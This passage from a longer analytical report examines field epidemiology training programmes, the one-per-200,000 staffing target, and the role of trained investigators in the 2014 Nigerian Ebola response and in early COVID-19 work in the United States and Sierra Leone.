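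The tiers also affect what the headline totals mean. Flint and colleagues report more than 22,000 graduates in August 2025, though their abstract gives "over 20,000". By June 2026, CDC's *Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP)* page reported more than 25,000 people trained since 1980, in more than 90 countries. Flint and colleagues write that the 98 programmes serve more than 200 countries, which must include territories, since the World Health Organization (WHO) has only 194 member states. The country count depends heavily on whether it includes every place that can send a trainee to a regional programme.

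Most of these graduates did not take the two-year course. Programmes with CDC's support had produced about 2,550 field epidemiologists by September 2011 and about 3,900 by December 2016, or roughly 260 a year. Yet *Field epidemiology training programs contribute to COVID-19 preparedness and response globally* (2022) gives a total of more than 18,000. At anything like the earlier rate, two-year courses could not have added 14,000 graduates in about six years, so most of the increase must have come from shorter courses. Figures from the Eastern Mediterranean fit this explanation. The regional network's *FETP Newsletter* (EMPHNET, 2026) lists 1,331 Advanced graduates, 543 Intermediate and 2,320 Basic. More than half of the region's graduates had therefore taken the Basic course, which lasts about three months.

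### A trainee's two years

EPIET fellows usually arrive with some public health experience. They start with a three-week course in outbreak investigation, surveillance and applied research, then spend 23 months at a training site, which may be a national public health institute in the European Union, Norway or Switzerland, or an office of WHO or ECDC. During the placement they also attend four or five one-week modules on subjects such as vaccines, laboratory methods and the statistics of disease over time. Courses take up about a tenth of the two years.

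At the site, the fellow investigates outbreaks, analyses or designs a surveillance system, does a research project and teaches. Fellows present their results at an annual scientific conference, much as EIS officers do each spring.

The number of outbreaks a trainee sees depends partly on what happens during those two years. Jones and colleagues report that trainees in CDC-supported programmes responded to about 3,300 outbreaks from 2005 to 2016. Combined with the graduation figures above, this gives a rough average:

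- outbreaks per year = 3,300 ÷ 12 = 275
- graduates per year = (3,900 − 2,550) ÷ 5.25 = about 257
- outbreaks per graduate = 275 ÷ 257 = about 1.1 over the two years

This is about 0.5 a year, close to the figure for separate Epi-Aids per EIS officer. The two periods don't match exactly. Several trainees often share an investigation, so each probably took part in more than one. Individual programmes can be much busier, and *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems* (2026) gives 1.8 outbreaks per graduate per year for Papua New Guinea. Still, the average suggests a two-year trainee may lead only one or two investigations before graduating.

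In February 2015 the ten trainees in Uganda's programme went to investigate a strange disease in Kampala, the capital, that had killed one person and made 24 others ill. They discovered that typhoid had already spread through much of the city, and traced it to contaminated water from uncontrolled underground sources. Like the EIS officers who investigated false alarms, they could not have known the size of the problem when they set out.

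### One field epidemiologist per 200,000 people

The usual international staffing standard is one trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. *One Field Epidemiologist per 200,000 Population* (Williams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) traces this number to surveys of American state health departments. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, a professional body, asked each state's chief epidemiologist how many epidemiologists the state had and how many it would ideally have. The ideal came to 1.1 to 1.4 per 100,000 people, and American researchers proposed one per 100,000 as an acceptable level.

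Between 2010 and 2012, CDC's experts on FETPs looked for a similar target for other countries. They halved the American figure to allow for the shortage of money and staff in poorer countries. They had little other data to use because no other country had comparable surveys.

CDC staff proposed the new target in *International Health Regulations* (Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues, 2012) as a way to measure progress towards the regulations of that name, which require WHO's members to be able to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership that the United States launched with 28 other countries, adopted the target in 2014. WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a standard review of how well a country can meet the regulations, included it the following year. The number comes from these tools for measuring compliance, though writers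 now often credit it to the regulations themselves. CDC's experts intended it as a rough check of "minimal adequacy", but the evaluation tool calls it an "optimal target".

The calculation rests on weak assumptions. State officials were estimating their own departments' needs and may have asked for more staff than they required. But the surveys left out federal and local epidemiologists, so they understated the total American workforce. A country with frequent epidemics and few laboratories may need more investigators per person than an American state, but the target gives it half as many.

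The American surveys counted anybody working as an epidemiologist, whatever their training. CDC's experts had no such data for other countries, so they counted only graduates of Intermediate and Advanced FETPs. This excludes Frontline graduates and people who learned the work on the job, so a country without an FETP could have many capable investigators and still score zero. Williams and colleagues add that most health ministries use no standard definition of a field epidemiologist, which makes it hard to compare countries.

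Few countries meet the target. Williams and colleagues found that 3 of the 17 countries with CDC-supported programmes had reached it. The GHS Index (2019), a comparison of countries' readiness for epidemics, found evidence of enough field epidemiologists in 19% of countries. That figure is seven years old and depends on what countries could demonstrate, so the true share may be higher. *Field epidemiology training in Tunisia* (Charaa, Letaief and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 Intermediate graduates by 2024, or 0.83 per 200,000 people. *South Africa field epidemiology training program* (2019) says South Africa needs 275 or more field epidemiologists, but nobody had counted how many the country had, so its shortfall was unknown.

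*Protecting Communities from Behind the Scenes* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,900 field epidemiologists across Africa, against a need for 6,000. It also gives the continent's population as more than 1.5 billion, which would require at least 7,500 field epidemiologists at one per 200,000 people. The estimate of 6,000 is therefore probably based on an older population figure or another method. On either figure, Africa has less than a third of the field epidemiologists it needs.

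Large countries would take a long time to train enough field epidemiologists. In *Costing Framework for International Health Regulations (2005)*, Katz, Haté and colleagues (2012) estimated the cost of complying with the regulations for a model Southeast Asian country of 60 million people. Their budget covers up to 16 trainees a year. They assumed that the country already had its 300 field epidemiologists, but a country starting with none would need almost 19 years to train them at that rate, even if nobody left. Some large countries have tripled or quadrupled their classes and opened Intermediate programmes outside the capital.

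A national total can also mislead, because epidemiologists tend to gather in big cities. Tunisia's ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.57 when Charaa and colleagues count only people working at regional and local level. Williams and colleagues warn that a small country could easily reach the target, creating a false sense of security while whole regions had no epidemiologists. They suggest that a very large country might do better to put at least a few in every region before focusing on the national ratio.

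A bigger omission for the claim about readiness is practice. Ijaz and colleagues wanted to count people active in public health, but that can include an official who has not investigated an outbreak for ten years. Elsewhere in the paper, they propose a rapid response team in every major administrative area, with each team doing at least two field outbreak investigations a year. They cite no evidence that two are enough, but such a standard comes closer to measuring whether people are ready than a count of certificates does.

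### Who stays, and in what job

Jones and colleagues estimate that about 80% of recent graduates still work for their national health ministry or its equivalent, and say that the figure approaches 100% in many countries. This is encouraging, though most of those making the estimate worked for CDC, the programmes' main foreign supporter. The estimate also covers only recent graduates and counts any job in the ministry.

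High retention alone would not give a country enough investigators. *Creating "boots on the ground"* (2023) reports that the Philippines, despite having its own FETP, was still short of practising field epidemiologists and had not met the target of one per 200,000 people. The country's Northern Luzon region used Intermediate training to reduce the shortage.

Graduates need suitable jobs to use what they have learned. Some governments have created posts such as provincial epidemiologist, and others have made an FETP certificate a requirement for existing posts. Where no such job exists, graduates often return to their old work, which may make little use of their new skills. Flint and colleagues found that published evaluations reported the same problem and attributed it to senior managers not understanding what field epidemiologists could do. High turnover is another problem. *Main challenges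 of the detection in the context of global health security* (2022), a review of 94 Joint External Evaluations, found it in 16 countries and an uneven spread of staff across districts in 29.

Promotion is good for graduates and can be good for their ministries, but it may take them away from casework. *Field Epidemiology Training Program global evaluation* (Moore, Rémy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,493 Intermediate and Advanced graduates from 49 countries in 2022. Of these, 83% supervised other people and 87% said the training had helped them get their current job. The researchers recruited partly by asking graduates to pass the survey on, so people with successful careers and strong ties to the programme may have been more likely to answer. Supervisors can train the next class and direct a response, which every programme needs, but they probably interview fewer patients than they used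 to.

### National ownership and foreign money

Supporters of FETPs stress that the programmes belong to the countries that run them. Trainees in a health ministry can work on the ministry's own problems from the start, so officials benefit before anyone has graduated. Graduates can then take over as directors and mentors, and the foreign advisor can leave. Some evidence supports this argument. Of the 19 programmes that began between 1980 and 2000 with CDC's involvement, 17 were still training people when Jones and colleagues wrote. Schneider and colleagues report that 21 of the 43 programmes CDC had helped to establish no longer needed its money or technical help by 2011. Thailand's programme has also taken trainees from neighbouring countries.

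Yet most programmes started with foreign money, and many continued to rely on it. At the end of 2016, CDC still supported 30 Advanced programmes that served 49 countries. A programme that no longer takes CDC's money may have found another donor, so independence from CDC does not prove that the national government pays for it.

Donors can influence the work as well as pay for it. Much of their support has come through campaigns against HIV, malaria and polio, just as the EIS depended on money for particular diseases. National and foreign priorities often coincide. Pakistan, for example, wanted polio gone as much as the donors did. In 2014 the North Waziristan area had a fifth of the world's polio cases, and Pakistan's FETP placed two trainees there and in the neighbouring area to rebuild surveillance and vaccination work. Cases in North Waziristan fell from 70 in 2014 to none in 2016, though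 the trainees were only part of a much larger campaign. The difficulty comes when no donor has chosen to fund a ministry's most urgent problem.

The training is fairly cheap. For their model country, Katz and colleagues put the annual cost of human resources, mostly FETP training, at $620,649 to $653,009 in 2005 prices. That is about $40,000 for each of 16 trainees and less than half of 1% of the yearly cost of complying with the regulations. It excludes the salaries of the 300 epidemiologists after they graduate, which are a permanent expense. A ministry that chooses a programme's trainees and directs their work can still lose the programme if a foreign government stops paying for it. That risk became much more serious when the United States began cutting its funding in 2025.

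## Ebola in West Africa and Nigeria, 2014 to 2016

Ebola virus disease spreads through contact with the blood or other body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Health workers stop an outbreak by isolating patients, burying the dead safely, and monitoring patients' contacts for 21 days. *Surveillance Training for Ebola Preparedness in Côte d’Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, and Mali* puts the West African epidemic's toll by January 2016 at 28,616 reported cases and 11,310 deaths, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths after an infected traveller reached Lagos, a city of 21 million people.

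Nigeria already had an FETP, the Nigeria Field Epidemiology and Laboratory Training Program. *Ebola Response Impact on Public Health Programs, West Africa, 2014–2017* credits the country's trained epidemiologists with keeping the virus from spreading widely. If correct, this is strong evidence for such programmes, but Nigeria also differed from the other three countries in several other ways.

### Ninety-three days in Nigeria

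The traveller developed a fever on 17 July 2014 in a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia, where doctors were observing him for possible Ebola. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) reports that he left against medical advice and flew to Lagos on 20 July by way of Ghana and Togo. He was very ill when he landed and went straight to a private hospital. The staff asked him about Ebola, but he said he knew of no exposure, and they treated him for malaria. When the treatment failed, they isolated him, sent a blood sample for testing and alerted the health authorities. Lagos University Teaching Hospital confirmed Ebola on 23 July, according to *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016). He died two days later. He had potentially exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital.

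On 23 July the federal health ministry and Lagos State also opened a centre to manage the response. Nigeria had run a similar operations centre for polio eradication since October 2012, and its staff came to Lagos that day to set up the new one. The deputy head of the polio centre became incident manager. Shuaib and colleagues say the government based this choice on experience with this kind of organisation rather than on rank. The second in command was a senior Lagos health official who could get people and money from the state. Six teams handled work such as contact tracing, patient care and airport screening. After each meeting, staff listed every task with its due date and the person responsible.

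Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, write that CDC, which Frieden then directed, had experts in Lagos within 72 hours. In the first week after the diagnosis, CDC added 13 people from FETPs (trainees, graduates and trainers), and over the next two weeks it helped to mobilise 40 physicians from Nigeria's own programme. The two groups may overlap, so the field-epidemiology contingent numbered between 40 and 53. More than a dozen epidemiologists from the Nigerian programme, WHO and CDC managed the contact tracing, and the plan for Lagos provided for over 150 contact tracers.

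WHO brought in 25 of its polio staff from other states, and nine who already worked in the two affected states joined them. However, polio workers are hard to separate from field epidemiologists, because Vaz and colleagues count trainees of the Nigerian FETP among the polio surveillance staff who made up most of the technical team. Polio was evidently part of the trainees' routine work.

The tracers visited each contact every day, took their temperature and asked about symptoms. They sent in the results by mobile phone, a method the polio programme had used to track its vaccination teams. By 24 September they had made about 18,500 visits to 894 contacts, an average of 20.7 each, so they can have missed very few of the 21 days. Vaz and colleagues give a final count of 892 contacts, of whom the tracers lost only one. *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings*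 (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017), a teaching exercise from the Nigerian programme, gives 899, but follow-up was nearly complete by either count.

But in one serious lapse, a contact who was already ill secretly flew to Port Harcourt, in Rivers State, on 1 August for treatment. Investigators did not try to reach the other passengers until more than 21 days had passed. They found none who had fallen ill, but the trip led to four confirmed cases in Rivers State and 530 contacts there, or 59% of all contacts nationally. The final follow-up rate of 99.9% does not reflect this lapse, because it measures only the share of listed contacts who completed their follow-up.

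Other parts of the response went badly too. Money arrived slowly, and Lagos State and outside organisations had to pay for the early work. Few health workers were willing to care for Ebola patients, which delayed the first isolation ward. Inaccurate press reports frightened people, and some drank large amounts of salt water to protect themselves. Even so, the last case in Lagos occurred on 18 August and the last in Port Harcourt on 31 August. WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October, after an outbreak of 93 days.

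### Late recognition in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone

The first known patient in the West African epidemic was an 18-month-old boy in Guéckédou district, Guinea, in December 2013. Guinea's health ministry reported an outbreak on 21 March 2014, according to Nyenswah, Fahnbulleh and colleagues (2014) in *Ebola Epidemic*. WHO declared an outbreak two days later, by which time Guinea had 49 confirmed cases and 23 deaths, according to *Post-epidemic health system recovery*. The next day Liberia announced six suspected cases, five of them fatal. The virus had therefore been spreading for about three months before anyone began to trace it.

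CDC had a team in Guinea within a week of the first report. Cases seemed to decline in April, and by May only two CDC staff remained. According to Dahl, Kinzer and colleagues in *CDC's Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic*, residents were probably not reporting cases, since many distrusted the government and outsiders. Health authorities realised only in June that they had not contained the outbreak. CDC activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, and WHO declared an international emergency in early August, almost eight months after the first case.

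It is unclear how many trained investigators each country had at the start. *Ebola Surveillance* (2016) lists a shortage of trained staff among the main obstacles in all three, and CDC had no office in any of them. *Notes from the Field* (Sandi, Barrie and colleagues, 2017) reports that Kambia, a district in Sierra Leone, had three surveillance officers for about 344,000 people when its first case appeared in September 2014. That is one officer per 115,000 people, a better ratio than the international target of one field epidemiologist per 200,000, although these officers may not have had the training that the target requires. They still could not keep up, and the district added a fourth officer in October and had to increase the number three more times.

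Delay made the work much harder. A CDC model of the epidemic in Liberia estimated that the number of cases at the peak would roughly triple for each month that the authorities put off a larger response. Nigeria's figures show what this would have meant for contact tracing:

- visits per case in Nigeria = 18,500 ÷ 20 = 925
- visits needed at that rate for Liberia's 10,675 reported cases = 925 × 10,675 = about 9.9 million

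The true number would have been lower, because many patients in a large epidemic share contacts. But a few dozen more trained people would not have allowed Liberia to follow up every case as Nigeria did.

### The people CDC sent

Published deployment totals for CDC's response differ because the sources count differently. *Safe and Effective Deployment of Personnel to Support the Ebola Response* (Rouse, Zarecki and colleagues) counts each trip as a deployment and includes some staff from partner organisations. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) and the Ebola Response* (2015) counts EIS officers who went anywhere for the response, including American states and the operations centre in Atlanta.

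| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments to the three countries, to March 2016 | 2,292 | Rouse and colleagues |
| CDC responders sent there, to March 2016 | about 1,450, of whom 455 went more than once | Dahl and colleagues |
| CDC staff who took part anywhere, to July 2015 | more than 3,000 | Frieden and Damon |
| EIS officers who deployed anywhere, to March 2015 | 158, of whom 50 went more than once | CDC |

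A total of more than 3,000 deployments is therefore too high for West Africa alone, and is plausible only if it includes the roughly 1,300 deployments within the United States.

The 158 officers were the entire corps. They contributed 6,903 days, or about 44 days each, but CDC did not say how many of them went to West Africa. Frieden and Damon report that more than 1,200 CDC employees had gone to the affected countries by July 2015, so even if every EIS officer had gone, the corps would have supplied at most about 13% of them. Officers also went to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Indiana in 2014 to work on MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS)* (2015).

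Dahl and colleagues describe the work of CDC's teams without separating out what the EIS officers did. The teams investigated cases, traced contacts, managed databases, trained local staff, and advised on infection control and safe burials. They did not treat patients. In Sierra Leone, CDC also ran a laboratory that tested about 26,000 specimens.

Tours were short. Rouse and colleagues give an average of 32 days in Liberia and 36 in Guinea and Sierra Leone, against an ideal of at least three months. Most of the responders were volunteers with jobs and families to return to. At the peak, CDC had about 200 people in the three countries every day, and the length of a tour determined how many replacements it needed:

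- with 36-day tours: 200 ÷ 36 × 30 = about 167 new arrivals a month
- with 90-day tours: 200 ÷ 90 × 30 = about 67 new arrivals a month

Each new arrival had to learn the job and get to know the local officials. *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security* (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the constant rotation disrupted the work and CDC's relations with its partners.

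Other countries' field-epidemiology programmes helped fill the gaps. CDC had few French speakers for Guinea, so it recruited graduates and trainees of the FETP in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whom Dahl and colleagues call particularly experienced and effective. Nigeria sent 196 public health professionals to Liberia and Sierra Leone (Eteng, Ilesanmi and colleagues, 2026, *Commemorating a decade of service*). *South-South cooperation as a mechanism to strengthen public health services in Africa* reports that the African Union sent more than 850 health workers from 18 countries, though many were doctors and nurses rather than epidemiologists.

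*Learning from the Epidemiological Response to the 2014/15 Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2019) gives some evidence of how well training had prepared the epidemiologists who went. It surveyed 105 of them, from about 25 countries. For 62%, this was their first deployment abroad, and 64% had completed or were completing an FETP. Asked what skills they wished they had had, 27% of those with FETP training named technical skills, compared with 29% of the others. In both groups, 15% wanted better leadership and management skills.

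FETP training may still have made a difference, because respondents reported gaps they had noticed in themselves, and better-trained people may notice more. The researchers also recruited respondents by asking people to forward the survey, so the sample may not be representative. Still, few respondents felt weak in basic epidemiology. Many more wished they had known which organisation was responsible for what, and casework on small outbreaks is unlikely to teach this.

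### Whether trained investigators made the difference

Most published explanations of Nigeria's success come from people whose organisations took part in the response. Shuaib and colleagues, who worked for the health ministries, CDC, WHO and other agencies involved, mostly credit speed and the operations centre. Vaz and colleagues, nearly all from WHO, credit the polio programme. Frieden and Damon praise both the polio programme and investment in training epidemiologists. These explanations are plausible and overlap, but nobody has been able to estimate how many cases Nigeria would have had without any one of these advantages.

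Nigeria's greatest advantage may have been starting with one known patient. Investigators learned of him within days of his arrival and could trace all the other cases back to him. Nigeria also had four months' warning, which is why the hospital asked him about Ebola. In Guinea, no one was looking for Ebola when the first patients fell ill.

Mali and Senegal also had imported cases, with two separate introductions in Mali, and neither had a large epidemic. Yet CDC thought surveillance officers in their border districts needed emergency training. CDC helped both countries, as it did Nigeria, so their outcomes can't show what happens without trained investigators. But they suggest that a country could contain an imported case without a programme as large as Nigeria's.

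A field-epidemiology corps also can't investigate a case until somebody recognises it. The United States had the EIS when the first patient diagnosed with Ebola there went to hospital, but the staff did not consider the disease on his first visit, despite his fever and recent travel from Liberia. Two nurses later caught it from him.

Early laboratory results gave Nigeria's government a reason to act within three days and allowed doctors to release people who did not have Ebola. Laboratories tested blood from 61 suspected patients, and 42 were negative. Field epidemiologists can decide whom to test, but they depend on others to run the laboratory.

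Stronger hospitals are a less convincing explanation. The private hospital did well to suspect Ebola and isolate the patient. But 12 of the 20 patients caught the virus in two Lagos health facilities, and 11 of the 20 were health workers.

Nigeria's polio operations centre is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it gave the field epidemiologists much of what they needed to be useful: a leader, a working routine, experienced staff and a way to collect data. Liberia, by contrast, began with a large, unwieldy task force of senior politicians and officials. In late July 2014 CDC advised the health ministry to replace it with a system like Nigeria's. The ministry did so, but the epidemic still grew until the autumn, so an operations centre was evidently not enough once the virus had spread so widely.

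Nigeria was also lucky. The traveller was too ill to go anywhere but a hospital. If he had felt better, he might have spent several days in a crowded part of Lagos before anyone suspected Ebola. The man who flew to Port Harcourt could also have infected other passengers, and investigators would have found them too late.

The trained investigators still mattered. Somebody had to list nearly 900 contacts, arrange a daily visit to each, and decide what to do when one developed a fever. Many of the people who did this work had responded to emergencies before. In 2010 the Nigerian programme and EIS officers had investigated an outbreak of lead poisoning from small-scale gold mining, which Shuaib and colleagues cite as useful preparation. This experience is the best support in the Nigerian case for the claim that routine work keeps people ready, but nobody compared staff who had done more casework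 with staff who had done less.

Later events in the three worst-affected countries support the same conclusion, with the same limits. In early 2016, after WHO had declared the end of continuous transmission, new clusters appeared. Health workers held them to two cases in Sierra Leone, ten in Guinea and three in Liberia, according to *Resources needed for US CDC's support to the response to post-epidemic clusters*. By then these countries had laboratories, foreign help and local staff with many months of experience with Ebola. Formal field-epidemiology training there was just beginning, so it can't have been the main reason for the improvement. The staff's experience may have been, but the quick response and the laboratories could also explain it.

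The evidence is more discouraging for a visiting corps. CDC's team reached Guinea quickly in March 2014 but did not prevent the epidemic. Once cases were growing fast, the shortage of investigators was only one of several problems. In CDC's model, the epidemic would start to decline once more than 70% of patients were in effective isolation and the dead were receiving safe burials. That required beds, burial teams and local people's trust. In September 2014, villagers in Guinea killed eight people who had come to work on the response.

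The comparison suggests only that trained investigators already working in a country can help contain an imported disease if doctors recognise it early, a laboratory can confirm it, and a functioning organisation gives them staff and vehicles. It does not show that Nigeria would have failed without its FETP, or that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have stopped the epidemic with one.

### What CDC and the affected countries built afterwards

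CDC concluded that it needed more people who could deploy quickly and stay longer. In June 2015 it set up a Global Rapid Response Team, which Stehling-Ariza and colleagues describe. The team had 18 full-time responders and a roster of more than 400 other CDC staff, who kept their ordinary jobs but were on call for two months a year. At least 50 were on call at any time. The roster was closer to a working reserve than Langmuir's list of former officers had been, because CDC recorded each person's skills, offered regular training, and got supervisors to agree in advance to release staff during their on-call months.

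The team was meant to allow tours of up to six months. From September 2015 to December 2016, it sent people out 291 times for a total of 10,148 days, or an average of 35 days each time. That is about the same as during the Ebola epidemic, although the average includes work at the operations centre in Atlanta and some emergencies that didn't need long tours. Most of those days went to the Zika epidemic in the Americas. The team also worked on yellow fever in Angola and the aftermath of a hurricane in Haiti.

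In West Africa the emphasis was on training people locally. During the epidemic, CDC's FETP unit ran an emergency course for 185 surveillance staff in Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Senegal. Participants learned on the job, with help from mentors. Three months later, their districts were reporting disease more promptly and analysing the data better. CDC also opened offices in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and all three countries started Frontline FETPs.

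Sierra Leone's programme began in 2016 with money from CDC and added an Intermediate course in 2017. By October 2024, 317 people had completed the Frontline course and 103 the Intermediate course (Gebru, Henderson and colleagues, 2025, *The crucial role the field epidemiology training program played in preparedness*). The programme takes government staff from agriculture, defence and environmental protection as well as health, and Intermediate trainees must promise to stay in government for two years after they graduate. If all 103 Intermediate graduates still did this work, they would meet the international target for a population of 20.6 million, more than twice that of Sierra Leone. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the health ministry sent many of the people the programme had trained to help with the response.

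## COVID-19 and the limits of a small corps, 2020 to 2023

On 21 January 2020 CDC opened its emergency operations centre for COVID-19 and sent a team to Washington State to investigate the first known American case, a traveller who had returned from China. *CDC Deployments to State, Tribal, Local, and Territorial Health Departments* (Dirlikov, Fechter-Leggett and colleagues, 2020) counted 208 such teams sent to 55 health departments, at their request, by 25 July. CDC carried out 28 Epi-Aids for the influenza pandemic in all of 2009, according to Coronado and colleagues.

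The 208 teams included 726 people, some of whom went more than once. Dirlikov and colleagues don't separate EIS officers from other CDC staff, and they leave out officers who already worked in state or local health departments. But the corps can't have supplied most of the 726. It had 155 officers in 2022, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2022 Annual Update* (2022). If it was about the same size in 2020 and every officer had joined a team, they would have made up about a fifth of the total. CDC also used the rapid response roster it had created after the Ebola epidemic. CDC's *Message from the Director* puts this roster at 350 to 400 staff and reports that some went to American states and territories.

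Current and former EIS officers did some of the early research on how the virus spread. Hannah Kirking, a CDC epidemiologist and former EIS officer, wanted to measure its spread within households. CDC's *COVID-19 Response is a Family Affair for EIS Alums* describes how she recruited Eric Pevzner, the head of the EIS, to lead a team in Utah, where the state epidemiologist was also a former officer, and then set up a second team in Wisconsin. According to Popular Science's *Meet the disease detectives fighting to understand COVID-19*, Pevzner took seven current and former officers to Salt Lake County in March. They collected swabs and blood from everyone in a patient's home and returned later to see who else had caught the virus. When doctors began to report that patients were losing their sense of smell, the team added the symptom to its questionnaire and went back to people it had already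 interviewed.

This is the alumni network Langmuir had hoped for. It quickly provided experienced people who trusted each other, though only eight in Utah.

### The nursing homes of King County

In the second half of February 2020, some of the roughly 130 residents of Life Care Center, a nursing home in Kirkland, near Seattle, began to develop fevers and coughs. Rapid tests for influenza were negative, but until 27 February CDC's criteria largely limited coronavirus testing to people who had travelled to China or had contact with a known case. On 28 February a laboratory confirmed that one resident had the virus, and the King County health department began an investigation with CDC's help.

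Temet McMichael, an EIS officer posted to the county health department, was the lead author of the main report, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. By 18 March the investigators had linked 167 cases to the home: 101 residents, 50 staff and 16 visitors. Thirty-four of the infected residents, about a third, had died, as had one visitor.

By the same date, at least 30 long-term care facilities in the county had a confirmed case. McMichael and colleagues thought the virus had spread partly because staff worked while ill and some worked in more than one facility. They also cited a lack of protective equipment, staff who did not always know how to use it, and managers who were slow to suspect the disease, partly because so few tests were available. On 13 March the federal agency that regulates nursing homes told them to keep out nearly all visitors and to check staff for symptoms.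 The Kirkland outbreak, by then the country's best known, very probably influenced this decision.

Investigators at a second King County nursing home found that checking for symptoms was inadequate. After a staff member tested positive, they tested 76 of the 82 residents on or about 13 March, whether or not the residents seemed ill. Kimball and colleagues reported that 23 had the virus. Thirteen of the 23 had no symptoms on the day of the test, and 10 of those 13 developed symptoms within a week. Isolating only residents who looked ill would therefore have missed more than half of those who could have been spreading the virus.

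On 2 April CDC and the nursing-home regulator issued national guidance on testing all residents, with Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, covering the cost. Dirlikov and colleagues say the guidance drew on the work in King County. Health departments also used repeated testing to interrupt outbreaks in Louisiana prisons and Washington homeless shelters.

The investigation is good evidence for the value of a standing corps. CDC had an officer in the county before the outbreak began, and the work contributed to national guidance less than five weeks after the first confirmed case in Kirkland. The investigation also supports the claim that skill carries over from small outbreaks to large ones. Respiratory disease in a nursing home is one of the most ordinary problems field epidemiologists investigate, so the setting was familiar even though the virus was new. However, nursing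 homes also lacked tests and staff, which guidance could not supply. More than 100,000 residents and staff of American long-term care homes had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, and nobody knows how many more would have died without the King County findings.

### When there are too many cases to investigate

At the first peak, in April 2020, the United States was reporting about 30,000 new cases a day. The table divides that number by the size of each of three groups of trained people. *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments* (Arrazola and Auer, 2022) provides the figure for state epidemiologists.

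| Group | People | New cases per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| EIS officers (2022) | 155 | 194 |
| CDC staff sent to health departments (January–July 2020) | 726 | 41 |
| Epidemiologists in state health departments (2021) | 4,136 | 7 |

Suppose that an investigator can interview two new patients a day, list their contacts and arrange for somebody else to follow them up. The true number depends on the disease and on how many people each patient has met, but two is enough to show the problem:

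- most new cases the EIS could handle = 155 × 2 = 310 a day
- most new cases the state epidemiologists could handle = 4,136 × 2 = 8,272 a day
- investigators needed at the April peak = 30,000 ÷ 2 = 15,000

The country passed 310 reported cases a day in the second week of March and 8,272 less than two weeks later, so a workforce almost 27 times as large would have gained very little time. Reported cases were doubling about every three days, and an epidemic has to double only 4.7 times to become 27 times as large. The actual limit came even earlier than reported cases suggest, because many infected people were never tested.

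Meeting the international staffing target would not solve this problem. The target is one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people, or about 1,660 for the United States. In 2021, the states already had about two and a half times that many epidemiologists, counting those with any kind of training. Arrazola and Auer report that the states wanted another 2,196 just to provide basic public health services.

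Sierra Leone averaged fewer than ten cases a day, few enough for its FETP to trace many infections to their source. Gebru and colleagues report that the programme's trainees and graduates had done so for 56% of 7,762 cases in the 27 months to June 2022. They also trained others to do the simpler work, including 610 contact tracers in and around the capital. By August they had listed 18,686 contacts, or about 2.4 per case, compared with about 45 per case during Nigeria's Ebola outbreak. Follow-up was evidently much less thorough, and the country probably had many undetected infections.

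FETP graduates in Sierra Leone had their clearest success at the border. The country began quarantining travellers from affected countries before it had a known case, and the graduates monitored those travellers. One graduate identified the country's first case in a man who had returned from France on 16 March 2020. By then 569 travellers had gone through quarantine, few enough for a small team to manage. This account comes from a paper written mostly by people who worked for organisations that ran or funded the programme, and it relies partly on interviews held more than two years after the events began.

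Help from abroad was also limited. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which WHO finds experts for countries that ask for them, made 249 deployments worldwide for COVID-19 between January 2020 and May 2023 (*Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*), an average of about six a month.

A corps that can't investigate every case can still choose the outbreaks it is most likely to learn from. CDC's teams concentrated on places where many people live or work close together. Of the 208 teams, 53 worked on long-term care homes, 24 on food-processing plants, 12 on prisons and jails, and 10 on services for homeless people. A third of the 90 COVID-19 reports in CDC's weekly bulletin up to 28 August came from these deployments. In July the meat company Tyson Foods said it would expand weekly testing of its workers, in line with CDC guidance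 and after an analysis of outbreaks in 23 states. CDC did not need 15,000 investigators to learn from these outbreaks, but what it learned could not replace the tracing that nobody was doing.

### Failures that more investigators could not have prevented

CDC sent its first coronavirus test kits to state laboratories in early February 2020. Many laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results, and CDC did not provide a workaround until the end of the month. Federal rules kept most hospitals and private laboratories from using their own tests. The virus spread undetected in several parts of the country during these weeks. A larger corps could not have repaired the kits, and investigators cannot tell a new disease from influenza without a test.

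CDC's narrow testing criteria are a more awkward example for supporters of the corps. The criteria excluded the patients who could have revealed that the virus was already spreading inside the country. The shortage of tests was one reason for the restriction, but CDC set the criteria, and the EIS is part of CDC. The agency had good investigators and still made a mistaken assumption about where the disease was.

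Officials can also give correct advice that leaders set aside. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a former EIS officer who headed CDC's work on respiratory diseases, warned reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that the disruption to daily life could be severe. Her warning angered President Trump, the White House took control of public statements about the virus, and CDC soon stopped its regular briefings. That October, Epimonitor carried *Open Letter by Epidemic Intelligence Service Officers Past and Present* (2020), which supported the agency. A corps can supply evidence and people who know how to explain it, but it has no power to close schools or cancel parades.

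More investigators would have helped most with failures like those in King County's nursing homes. A large enough local team could have visited every home in the county in the first week of March, identified staff who worked in more than one, and taught staff how to use protective equipment. This work required no new discovery, but the team would still have needed tests to find infected residents who had no symptoms.

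### Seattle and New York

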